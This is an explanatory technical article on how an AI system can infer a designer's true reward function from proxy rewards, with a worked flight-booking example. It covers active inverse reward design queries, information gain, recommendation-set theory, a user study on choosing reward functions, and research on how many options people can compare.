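# Eliciting a reward function: choosing from a list of candidates or setting weights on a few features

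## What a designer's choice of reward function reveals

A reward function assigns a number to an AI system's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. "Behaviour" here means a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that the system goes through. Planning systems and reinforcement learning systems search for the behaviour with the highest total reward, so designers use the reward function to state the task. Most reward functions are weighted sums of features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as the price of a ticket or a robot's distance from a person. The designer chooses the features and gives each one a weight that sets how much it counts. A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions.

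Designers rarely find the right weights at the first attempt. They usually train a policy, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight driving publications whose authors described how they had worked. In all eight cases, the designers had set up a linear reward and then adjusted it by trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that even four weights can be hard to get right, including in toy problems. Language models now do part of this work. In the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes candidate rewards as code, a policy is trained on each, and the model revises the more promising candidates. The resulting rewards are still mostly weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

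A system could also take over part of the search by asking the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed one way to do this and tested it on simulated designers. Their introductory example is small enough to compute by hand.

### Alice and the overnight flight

In a toy example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but she would pay five dollars to avoid a stop and three dollars to avoid an overnight leg. These trade-offs make up her true reward, the reward function that expresses what she wants, which she knows only implicitly. The reward function she writes down is a proxy reward, which may not match the true one.

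Alice starts with a weight of −1 on price and nothing else. The assistant picks a six-dollar flight, and she sees that a seven-dollar nonstop flight would have been better. She adds a weight of −5 on stops, and the assistant picks the seven-dollar flight. She considers the reward function finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights. The attributes below are one set that reproduces every choice in the story.

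| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Alice's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dollars | 1 | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
| Seven dollars | 0 | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
| Eight dollars | 1 | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

The six-dollar flight has two faults, but the stop alone was enough to explain why it was the wrong purchase. After she fixed that, the assistant bought the best flight on the list, so nothing she saw suggested that she had left out a weight.

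The list she worked with is the training environment. Suppose the assistant is then given a new list with two nonstop flights, one overnight at six dollars and one by day at eight. Her proxy gives the cheaper flight a higher reward. Her true reward is −9 for that flight and −8 for the daytime flight, so she loses one dollar's worth of value. Regret is this loss of true reward from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

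### The proxy as a piece of evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system should treat a proxy like Alice's as an observation about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environment where she tried it out. They assume that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. They assume nothing about how those proxies perform in other environments. Inverse reward design uses this assumption to infer a probability distribution over possible true rewards from the proxy, and the system takes that distribution as its belief.

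"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map contains no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava produces the same route as one that ignores it. The designer's choice of proxy therefore doesn't show whether the designer wants the robot to avoid lava. In the paper's simulation, lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the proxy literally drove into lava more often than one that considered the whole range of plausible reward functions and planned for the worst of them.

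The assumption becomes a formula, the likelihood of a proxy *w* when the true reward is *r\**:

$$P(w \mid r^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid w\,]\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid w'\,]\big)}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, and the expectation is the average true reward of the behaviour that *w* produces in the training environment. The denominator sums over all the proxies the designer could have chosen. The proxy's own numbers enter the formula only through the behaviour they lead to.

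The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the designer picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing correctly. Mindermann and colleagues set β to 0.5 in their simulations. At that value, a designer comparing two behaviours one unit of reward apart picks the better one 62% of the time, and if they are four units apart, 88% of the time. Because β multiplies the reward, its value is meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the system proceeds as though it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces, so a larger β amounts to more data from the same choice.

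Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula fits many kinds of human feedback besides proxy rewards, including comparisons, demonstrations and switching a robot off, once one specifies the set of options and the behaviour that each option stands for. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still models six feedback types this way. Jeon and colleagues also note that when the option set is only implicit, the system may assume the wrong one, which makes its inference worse. A system that shows the designer an explicit list avoids that mistake.

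### One update by hand

Suppose Alice can choose from three proxies. The first counts only price and leads to the six-dollar flight. The second counts price and stops and leads to the seven-dollar flight. The third counts price and overnight legs and leads to the eight-dollar flight. The system initially assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible true rewards. Alice chooses the second proxy, and β is 0.5.

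| Possible true reward | Value of the six-, seven- and eight-dollar flights | Probability of Alice's choice | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, stops and overnight legs matter | −14, −10, −13 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Price and stops matter | −11, −7, −13 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Only price matters | −6, −7, −8 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The first row's likelihood is exp(−5) divided by exp(−7) + exp(−5) + exp(−6.5), which is 0.74. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the three products to sum to one.

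The second and third candidates both give the seven-dollar flight a value of −7, so the numerator is the same for both. But if only price mattered, Alice passed up a better option. The denominator accounts for this, and the probability of the price-only candidate drops from a third to a sixth.

The sum over the proxies that the designer might have chosen also takes most of the computation, because the system must solve a planning problem to work out the behaviour each proxy would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate the sum for a large space of proxies. A short list of options requires little computation.

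The update does not identify the overnight penalty. The correct candidate, in the first row, ends up slightly behind the one that ignores overnight legs. The gap comes entirely from the mistakes Alice might have made, since a designer who dislikes overnight flights would have been slightly more likely to choose the eight-dollar option. The gap closes as β rises, because her choice is then nearly certain under both candidates.

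### Why one final proxy is not enough

If the designer never errs, the system learns only two inequalities from the final proxy in this example. The price weight is fixed at −1, a stop costs her *s* dollars, and an overnight leg costs her *x* dollars. The seven-dollar flight beats the six-dollar flight whenever *s* is more than 1, because both are overnight flights and *x* cancels. It beats the eight-dollar flight whenever *x* is less than *s* + 1. An overnight penalty of zero and Alice's penalty of three dollars both satisfy these inequalities.

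More answers of the same sort would not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain that, for any source of data, reward functions fall into groups whose members would generate identical data, so no amount of that data can separate two members of a group. They add that this is often harmless, because the system doesn't need to tell reward functions apart if they all lead to the same later decisions. In Alice's case the difference matters, because the reward functions in her group favour different flights on the new list.

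Her final proxy identifies the best flight but doesn't show whether she would prefer the eight-dollar flight or the six-dollar one, neither of which was ever best. That comparison would isolate the overnight leg. Both flights have a stop, so *s* cancels, and the eight-dollar flight is better exactly when *x* is more than 2. The flights on the new list also differ in price by two dollars, so her answer would settle that purchase too. Mindermann and colleagues note that picking the best of *n* proxies has at most *n* possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can recover any of their *n*! orderings. For three proxies, that is at most three outcomes versus six.

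The system can also respond to the problem by simply being cautious, as the lava robot was. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, training a policy against a set of plausible rewards. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Another option is to vary the environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments and the system combines them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments in which to revise the reward.

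Active inverse reward design keeps the same environment but changes which proxies Alice can choose from. The system withholds the proxies that lead to the best flight, so Alice must choose among worse ones, and it then applies the update above to each choice. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a feature never occurs in the training environment, as with lava, no question about that environment will reveal its weight. The system can learn the weight of overnight flights this way because Alice's list already included some.

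The questions take two forms. In a discrete query, the designer picks the best from a finite list of complete reward functions. Alice might see two that ignore stops. One counts only price and leads to the six-dollar flight, while the other also penalises overnight legs and leads to the eight-dollar flight.

In a feature-weight query, the designer sets the weights of a few free features and the system fixes the rest. Suppose the system fixes the weight on price at −1 and the weight on stops at 0. Alice might move a slider for the weight on overnight legs and see the purchase switch from the six-dollar flight to the eight-dollar flight when the weight drops below −2.

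Suppose Alice answers the discrete query by picking the option that leads to the eight-dollar flight. Under the model, the probability of that answer is 0.62 if she minds overnight legs and 0.27 under either of the other candidates. Her answer therefore raises the probability of the correct candidate, that she minds overnight legs, from 0.39 to 0.60.

After this answer, the assistant still buys the overnight ticket, with a regret of one dollar. Like the agent in Mindermann and colleagues' work, it acts on the average reward under its belief. The average overnight penalty is now 0.60 × 3, or about 1.8 dollars, slightly less than the two-dollar price difference between the flights on the new list. A second answer of the same kind raises the probability to 0.77 and the average penalty to 2.3 dollars, so the assistant buys the daytime ticket and the regret falls to zero.

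That second step assumes Alice's errors are independent, so that repeating a question gives new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is a simplification. A real person who misreads a comparison once may well misread it the same way again, and the formula would then count one mistake twice.

### How much a question is worth before anyone answers it

The system needs some way to rank possible questions in advance. Mindermann and colleagues use expected information gain, which rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

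$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero bits when one outcome is certain and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a query is

$$\text{gain} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\,H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\,\big]$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her true reward, averaged over its current belief about that reward.

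For the question about the six- and eight-dollar flights, the system starts from the belief in the table above and predicts a 41% chance that Alice prefers the eight-dollar flight. That gives a first term of 0.97 bits. Her answers are noisy, so the system could not predict them well even if it knew the true reward, and the second term is 0.89 bits. The gain is only 0.09 bits. If Alice never made mistakes, the second term would be zero and the gain from the same question would be 0.96 bits.

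A useless question would offer two proxies that both put −1 on price and −5 on stops, one with an overnight weight of 0 and the other with −1. Both lead to the seven-dollar flight, so Alice has no reason to prefer either. She picks at random, which makes the first term a full bit. The second term is also a full bit, because knowing her true reward would not help to predict a random choice, so the gain is zero. A system that ranked questions only by its uncertainty about the answer would still put this question above the useful one, at 1 bit against 0.97.

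*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes this failure in methods that leave out the second term, which keep returning to places where the answers are mostly noise. A good question is one where each possible true reward strongly predicts an answer, but different rewards predict different answers. The paper also shows that the formula equals the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about the true reward. In the flight example, that entropy is 1.48 bits before the question and 1.39 on average after it, a fall of 0.09 bits, which matches the formula's result. Entropy over answers is much easier to compute, since a query has a handful of possible answers and there may be a million possible true rewards.

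A question can still yield information about the true reward without reducing regret. Learning whether Alice minds stops gives the system some information, but doesn't help it choose between two nonstop flights. Information gain counts all uncertainty about the true reward alike, which suits a designer who cannot say in advance what choices the system will face. When the designer can, some of the questions that score well on information gain will be about weights that never change a purchase.

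## Asking the designer to choose from a short list

The system can use expected information gain to score a given question, but to use discrete queries, it must also find questions that score well. Even a small set of candidate reward functions can be combined into far too many lists to score them all. Mindermann and colleagues therefore do the slow work before the designer sees anything, then build each list one option at a time.

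### Building the list

1. The system draws a pool of candidate reward functions at random. The pool in the simulations held 100, each with weights between −9 and 9.
2. It plans with each candidate in the training environment and stores a sample of the resulting trajectories.
3. It starts a list with one candidate picked at random. It then tries each of the others as the next entry, computes the expected information gain of each enlarged list, and keeps the entry that gives the highest gain. It repeats this until the list is long enough.
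4. The designer looks at the list and picks the best option.
5. The system updates its belief, using the likelihood formula with only the listed options in the denominator, and goes back to step 3.

The system picks the first entry at random because a list with one option has only one possible answer. The information gain is zero for every option, so the system can't use it to choose between them.

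The system does all its planning in step 2. After that, it only calculates the value of the stored trajectories under different possible true rewards. Mindermann and colleagues used 5,000 true rewards sampled from the belief to estimate each gain, and report that far fewer samples also work.

A pool of 100 leaves out nearly every possible reward function, but a small random sample still covers most of what the system could do because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The pool limits only the options on the list. The system's belief can range over a much larger set, which had a million members in most of the simulations, so the system can identify a true reward that was never in the pool.

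A pool of 100 options contains 75,287,520 different lists of five. A greedy method builds one list by adding the best next option at each step, without revisiting earlier choices. This requires at most 100 evaluations per option, or fewer than 500 for the whole list. In simulation, Mindermann and colleagues found that greedy lists worked as well as the best of 10,000 random lists. That is encouraging, but the random sample covered only about one in 7,500 of the possible lists, and the researchers offer no proof.

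### Why a pair can teach more than the full list

In Mindermann and colleagues' discrete query about the six- and eight-dollar flights, Alice chooses between two poor reward functions. Both ignore stops, which matter to her more than anything else on the list, and both lead to flights she wouldn't buy.

The table compares this question with the other lists the system could have built from the same three flights. It assumes two rewards are equally likely to be the true one. Both include Alice's five-dollar penalty for a stop, but only one includes her three-dollar penalty for an overnight leg.

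| Flights on the list | Gain if Alice never errs | Gain at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six and eight dollars | 1 bit | 0.093 bits |
| Seven and eight dollars | 0 | 0.034 bits |
| Six and seven dollars | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.031 bits |

If the seven-dollar flight is on the list and Alice makes no errors, she picks it whether or not she minds overnight legs, so the system learns nothing from her choice. Without that flight on the list, she has to decide whether a daytime flight is worth two dollars more.

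If Alice sometimes makes mistakes, the system can still learn a little from lists with the seven-dollar flight. She prefers that flight to the eight-dollar one by three dollars under one candidate and by six under the other, so a mistake is more likely under the first. But she prefers it to the six-dollar flight by four dollars under both candidates, so the system learns nothing from that comparison, even when she makes a mistake.

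The table also shows how greedy construction can miss the best question. If the random first entry leads to the six- or eight-dollar flight, the system adds the other and finds the best question. If it leads to the seven-dollar flight, the system adds the eight-dollar flight and gets about a third as much information. Adding the six-dollar flight as well would lower the gain slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031 bits. A system could reduce this risk by trying several first entries and keeping the best list, though each attempt would take a few hundred evaluations.

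The difference in information between naming a favourite and comparing pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates. If a designer who makes no errors names the best of five, her answer is one of five possibilities and gives at most 2.3 bits. It settles only four of the ten pairwise comparisons. By asking about pairs, the system can eventually settle all ten and learn which of the 120 possible orderings is hers, which gives up to 6.9 bits.

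That takes several questions, however, because one answer about a pair gives at most one bit. The system needs at least seven such answers to recover the full ordering. A long list is therefore better if the designer will answer only one question. Short lists become more useful later, once the system has mostly found the best behaviour in the training environment and needs to learn about the rest. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' simulations, short lists overtook the full set of proxies after about five questions.

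### What earlier theory guarantees

Research on recommender systems had already produced a theory of short lists. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) considered a system that shows a customer a few products, both to offer her something she may want to buy and to learn about her taste from her choice. These purposes might seem to conflict, because her choice among the best products to offer may reveal little about her taste.

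Viappiani and Boutilier measured the usefulness of a question by its expected value of information, the average improvement in the system's next decision once it has the answer, rather than by information gain. They showed that, under this measure, the best list to recommend from is also the best list to ask about.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) sets out the proof at length. It is simplest for a customer who never errs. When she is asked to choose from a list, each product she might pick leads the system to recommend a product, and those recommendations form a new list. If she chooses from the new list herself, she does at least as well as by answering the original question and accepting the recommendation, because that recommendation is one of her options. So the new list, used as a set of recommendations,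 is worth at least as much as the original list used as a question. Any list is also worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a set of recommendations, because the system can recommend whatever she picks. The best list for one purpose must therefore be the best for the other.

In one example, a system chooses two of four laptops to show a customer, who cares only about speed or only about battery life, with equal probability. Two of the laptops are moderate, scoring 0.6 on one feature and 0.5 on the other. The other two are extreme, scoring 1 on one feature and 0.05 on the other. Within each pair, one laptop is better on speed and the other on battery life. Each moderate laptop has an expected value of 0.55 and each extreme one 0.525, so a system that picks the two highest expected values shows both moderate laptops, and the customer gets one worth 0.6. If the system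 had shown both extreme laptops, she would have got one worth 1.

Greedy construction falls between these results. It starts with a moderate laptop, because that is the best single recommendation, and adds the extreme one that suits the other kind of customer. The resulting list is worth 0.8 on average. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for a customer who never errs, a greedy list of *k* products achieves at least this fraction of the best possible value:

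$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

The fraction is 75% for pairs and 67% for lists of five, and it never falls below 63%. The proof relies on the fact that adding a product never lowers the expected value of the customer's favourite, and that a new product adds less to a long list than to a short one. The percentages also depend on measuring value upwards from zero. Alice's flights all have negative rewards, so the system would have to add a constant to them first, and the size of that constant would affect what 75% means in dollars.

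The guarantee weakens when people make mistakes. Under the choice model that Mindermann and colleagues use, the customer's errors lower the expected value of a choice between two products by at most 0.28/β. In Alice's example, where β is 0.5, that is about 56 cents. For a list of five, the limit is about $1.44. The best list to recommend from may no longer be the best question to ask, but it is worth at most that much less than the best question.

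None of these guarantees covers the lists in active inverse reward design, because that system selects lists by information gain. In the flight example, information gain fell when the list grew from two options to three, so the first of the two facts the proof relies on does not hold for information gain.

The two approaches also put different kinds of options on the list. Viappiani and Boutilier found that a customer who makes no errors never needs to see a product the system couldn't recommend, and each option on their best list is the system's top recommendation if the customer picks it. Mindermann and colleagues ask Alice to choose between two flights she would never buy. The difference comes from what the system knows about the decision ahead. If the assistant only had to buy from the original list, the question about the six- and eight-dollar flights would be useless, because it would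 buy the seven-dollar flight whatever she answered. If it already had the new list, with two nonstop flights, it could ask her which of those she preferred. Asking about inferior options makes sense when the designer has to answer before anyone knows what the system will face.

*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) extended the result to questions of any form. If the system can ask one question with *k* possible answers, the best question of the form "which of these *k* decisions is best?" has at least as high an expected value of information as any other. This result also assumes error-free answers.

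This stops being true once the system can ask a series of questions. Cohn and colleagues give the example of four decisions that the person might rank in any order. Two questions about pairs can eliminate at most two of the four, so the system may still be unable to identify the best one. With two questions about groups, it can find the best decision by asking first which half contains it and then which of the two in that half is better. But questions about groups are harder to answer unless the groups match categories that people already use. "Nonstop or one-stop?" might work for Alice, while a question about two arbitrary groups of driving policies probably wouldn't. Active inverse reward design asks a series of questions but picks each one as though it were the last, so a system that planned ahead could in principle do better.

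Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, applied the theory to a robot that doesn't know its operator's reward function. The decisions are whole policies, too many to try one by one. They showed that each policy on the best list is optimal for the average of some subset of the candidate rewards. Their method finds these subsets by solving an optimisation problem for each entry, and the greedy guarantee still applies.

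But a policy specifies what the robot does in every situation, which is a lot for an operator to take in. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the operator short trajectories that start from the same situation, chosen so that her answer would best predict which policy she would have picked. The guarantee doesn't extend to these trajectory questions, a tradeoff they accepted to get questions a person could answer.

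### What to show beside each option

A designer choosing between reward functions could look at their weights, the behaviour they produce or a summary of that behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues designed their questions so that a designer could answer them from the trajectories alone. They argue that each trajectory is optimal for some reward function, which should make it easier to understand than a random one. They also expect a designer with only a few options to inspect each one and answer almost perfectly, but they did not test this on people.

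In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested how people choose between reward functions. Their participants were reinforcement learning practitioners acting on behalf of a domain expert who knows what good behaviour looks like but can't write a reward function. The expert ranks some trajectories, and the practitioner looks for a reward function that fits the ranking.

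To help, the researchers devised a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes every pair of trajectories that the expert has compared and checks whether the reward function puts them in the same order:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs on which the two orderings agree and *Q* the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ counts pairs tied only in the reward function's ordering, and *Y*₀ counts pairs tied only in the expert's. The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the same behaviour still earns the most reward.

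Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a reward function assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (the three outcomes and the policy) form six pairs, and the reward function's ranking differs from the person's only on this one. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This is fairly high even though the disagreement is about a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

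The study had 11 participants, all of whom had done reinforcement learning research. The task took place in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its goal was to be hungry for as little time as possible. Each reward function consisted of four numbers.

Participants first saw 12 trajectories ranked by the expert, with video clips. They then chose between two reward functions, four times in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the reward functions. In the second, they also saw each function's alignment score, and in the third, they saw the score and a plot comparing the function's ranking with the expert's. They could return to the ranked clips in every condition. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better at the task than agents trained on the other.

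| | Reward functions only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload (1 to 7, lower is easier) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Both forms of help produced statistically significant improvements in success and workload. With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, though three made no mistakes. All 11 said the decision was easiest in one of the conditions with a score, and eight liked the version with the plot best. Two liked the score on its own least, because it compressed too much into one number. Participants were also faster on average with the score, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

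The results without help are worse than they first appear, because most of the choices had large consequences. In 11 of the 12 pairs that Muslimani and colleagues list, agents trained on the worse reward function avoided hunger for fewer than two of the 200 time steps on average, compared with roughly 30 to 50 for the better one. For example, (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) led to about 32 steps without hunger, while (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5), which differs only in the second number, led to about one. In all 11 pairs, the second number was positive in the worse reward function but not in the better one. That number presumably applies when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, in which case a positive value rewards it for staying hungry. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen.

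The study gives strong evidence that reading weights is a poor way to choose, but weaker evidence for the score. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task's own measure of success, rather than asking a person, and used the same measure to judge the participants' choices. The score was therefore based on an ideal ranking, and participants could do well by picking the higher number. A real expert would make mistakes, and those mistakes would affect the score. The comparison of times also leaves out the time needed to rank the trajectories. The sample was small, and two of the participants used an earlier version of the interface, with different instructions and no chance to play the game first.

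Someone would have to supply the ranking. A full ranking of 12 trajectories can carry almost 29 bits, about as much as 29 error-free comparisons of two trajectories. If the designer is also the expert, a system could use that ranking to update its belief directly, without asking her to pick a reward function. The score makes more sense when a practitioner has to satisfy someone else.

The study also did not test whether designers choose well when they can watch the behaviour that each reward function would produce, which is the question that matters most for active inverse reward design. Instead, the clips showed the trajectories that the expert had ranked.

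### Options that differ on many features

Even a designer who can see the behaviour may not be able to judge it. Mindermann and colleagues point out that when two options differ on many features, some differences favour one option and some the other. To compare them, she has to multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results, and she knows the weights only implicitly. Choosing between the six- and eight-dollar flights involves only one trade-off, between two dollars and an overnight leg. But in the simulated flight task, each flight had 20 randomly drawn features, so any two flights differed on all of them.

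Suppose Alice compares two such flights and each difference is worth one dollar to her. Eleven differences favour the first flight and nine favour the second, so the first is better by two dollars. If she misjudges which flight one of those eleven favours, the flights look equal to her, and if she misjudges two, she picks the worse flight.

Now suppose two flights are identical except that one costs two dollars more. Almost anyone would choose correctly. Yet the choice formula gives both comparisons the same 73% probability of a correct answer at a β of 0.5, because it depends only on the total difference in reward. That is probably too low for the simple comparison and may be too high for the complicated one.

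This also affects which questions the system asks, because information gain uses the same formula. The system does not avoid lists that are hard to judge, so it may select a question that would be very informative if the designer could answer it, and then treat her guess as evidence. Lowering β for lists with many differing features could correct for this, but someone would first have to measure how quickly people's accuracy falls as more features differ. Feature-weight queries instead give the designer fewer features to think about.

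## How many options people can compare

Adding options to a list makes it harder to judge, just as adding features does. An answer chosen from a longer list can carry more information because there are more possible answers. But people make more mistakes when they choose among many options, and they skip more of what they are shown. The best length depends on how quickly mistakes and skipping increase as the list grows, which only experiments with people can show.

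### The information in an imperfect answer

Suppose each of *K* options is equally likely to be the designer's true favourite. She names the wrong one with probability *e*, and her mistakes fall evenly on the other *K* − 1 options. The expected information gain is then

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 K - H(e) - e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The last two terms cover what the system couldn't predict even if it knew her favourite: whether she would slip and, if she did, which wrong option she would name.

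| Options | Error rate (illustrative) | Bits if she never errs | Bits at that error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.32 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 40% | 3.32 | 1.08 |

The error rates are invented to illustrate the formula. Lists of five come out best with these rates, but small changes in them could alter the result. If the designer erred on 34% of lists of five, each answer would give the system no more information than an answer about a pair. If she erred on fewer than 37% of lists of ten, those would beat the lists of five.

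The list of five gives about 1.7 times as much information as the pair, so pairs give more information per minute if the designer takes more than 1.7 times as long over the list.

Some of the extra mistakes on long lists are inevitable, because there are more wrong options to pick. In the table, the designer picks the better of two options 19 times as often as the worse one. In the list of five, she picks her favourite 16 times as often as any particular wrong option, and in the list of ten, 13.5 times as often. If the ratio stayed at 19, she would make mistakes on 17% of lists of five and 32% of lists of ten, but the list of ten would still give slightly more information, 1.40 bits against 1.31. A modest loss of concentration on the longer list is enough to make the shorter one more informative.

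The choice formula in active inverse reward design uses the same β for every list, so it includes no such loss. Even so, a longer list can yield less information. Suppose β is 0.5 and the designer's favourite is worth four units more than each of the others. She picks it 88% of the time from a pair, 65% of the time from a list of five and 45% of the time from a list of ten. Her choice yields 0.47, 0.68 and 0.59 bits respectively, and a list of five yields the most of any length. If β also falls as the list grows, the best length is shorter.

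The assumption that mistakes fall evenly is harder to defend. Suppose a designer errs on 20% of lists of five, and when she errs she always names the same runner-up in place of a given favourite. A system that modelled this pattern would get 1.60 bits from her answer rather than 1.20. A system that didn't would treat some of her mistakes as preferences.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people's inconsistency is biased in particular directions. They studied two datasets of human ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Asking more questions averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

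### Choice experiments with two, three and five options

In a choice experiment, respondents pick their favourite from each of a series of short lists, and researchers infer how much they value each attribute of the options. Economists use these experiments to estimate the monetary value of things like cleaner rivers, and market researchers use them to plan products. A discrete query relies on a similar inference, and researchers in these fields have worried for decades about how long the lists should be.

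Someone who skips a larger share of a longer list may still take in more overall. Suppose a respondent looks at 90% of the facts when she has two options, but only 70% when she has five. If every option comes with the same number of facts, she takes in 3.5 options' worth from the list of five, compared with 1.8 from the list of two. Skipping can also be sensible, since someone who has ruled out a holiday on price has no reason to read about the hotel.

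In *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks*, Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2020) tracked people's eyes over eight choices in which the lists grew, shrank or stayed the same length. People adapted their search quickly and almost completely, although some earlier findings had suggested that they would keep searching as before. When lists grew, the only habit that persisted was comparing the options one attribute at a time. A system can therefore probably change the length of its lists between questions without much disruption.

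Studies have reached different conclusions about the best number of options. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied both the number of options per question and the number of questions. Their statistical model let the amount of random error depend on both, which amounts to estimating a separate β for each survey design. They concluded that six questions with five options each were best for consistency.

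de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, ran a randomised comparison. They studied two medical decisions, flu vaccination and colorectal cancer screening, and for each one assigned 1,200 people at random to lists of different lengths. At the level of the whole group, every length predicted people's choices correctly, as long as the model allowed for differences in people's tastes and in how consistently they answered. For predicting individuals, three options looked most promising, with more than 93% of choices correct. That is the more relevant result for a system with a single designer, but the list length can't take all the credit. The 93% figure also depended on an elaborate statistical model that used information about each person.

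In environmental economics, *Effects of the number of alternatives in public good discrete choice experiments* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys in which people chose between the status quo and one, two or three alternatives. The surveys with two and three alternatives gave similar estimates of what people would pay, but the survey with one alternative gave different ones. With two or three alternatives, people also became more likely to choose the status quo as the questions went on, which the researchers attribute to complexity. They recommend pairing the status quo with a single alternative, partly because theory supports that design.

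Similarly, if every list included the reward function a designer was already using, she might start choosing it just to get through the questions. The system would count each of those choices as evidence that she liked it.

The recommendation of five options aims for consistent answers, three for accurate predictions about individuals, and two for trustworthy estimates of value. When a system questions one busy designer, the main goal is information per minute, so none of these recommendations determines how many options to show. They do suggest that the useful range is narrow and that there is no strong case for showing more than five.

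Lists can also change how people choose. *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* reviews earlier evidence that people who face many options often "satisfice", meaning they set a minimum standard and search until they find an option that meets it. Suppose a designer reads down a list of five and stops at the third. She has found the third option acceptable and the first two unacceptable, but she hasn't judged the last two. The choice formula would treat those two as rejected.

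A system could reduce these errors by shuffling the list, recording which options she opened, and leaving the unopened ones out of the formula's denominator. A satisficer's answer would still be less informative than a full comparison, but the system would no longer infer that she prefers her choice to options she never opened.

### Choice overload

Psychologists have asked whether long lists put people off choosing. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, 30% of people offered six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those offered 24. Scheibehenne and colleagues later pointed out, according to the British Psychological Society, that the effect had failed to appear in many experiments and that shops with more choice tend to do better. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes choice overload as close to conventional wisdom, but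 asks whether too few options might be the bigger problem.

This dispute has little bearing on whether a discrete query should have two options or five. The jam experiment measured how often shoppers bought jam, not how often they chose the wrong one. It also compared six options with 24, and few designers would watch 24 clips. Like the shoppers who walked away, though, a designer who finds the lists tiresome may stop answering, and then the system learns nothing more.

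### Comparing model outputs and robot behaviour

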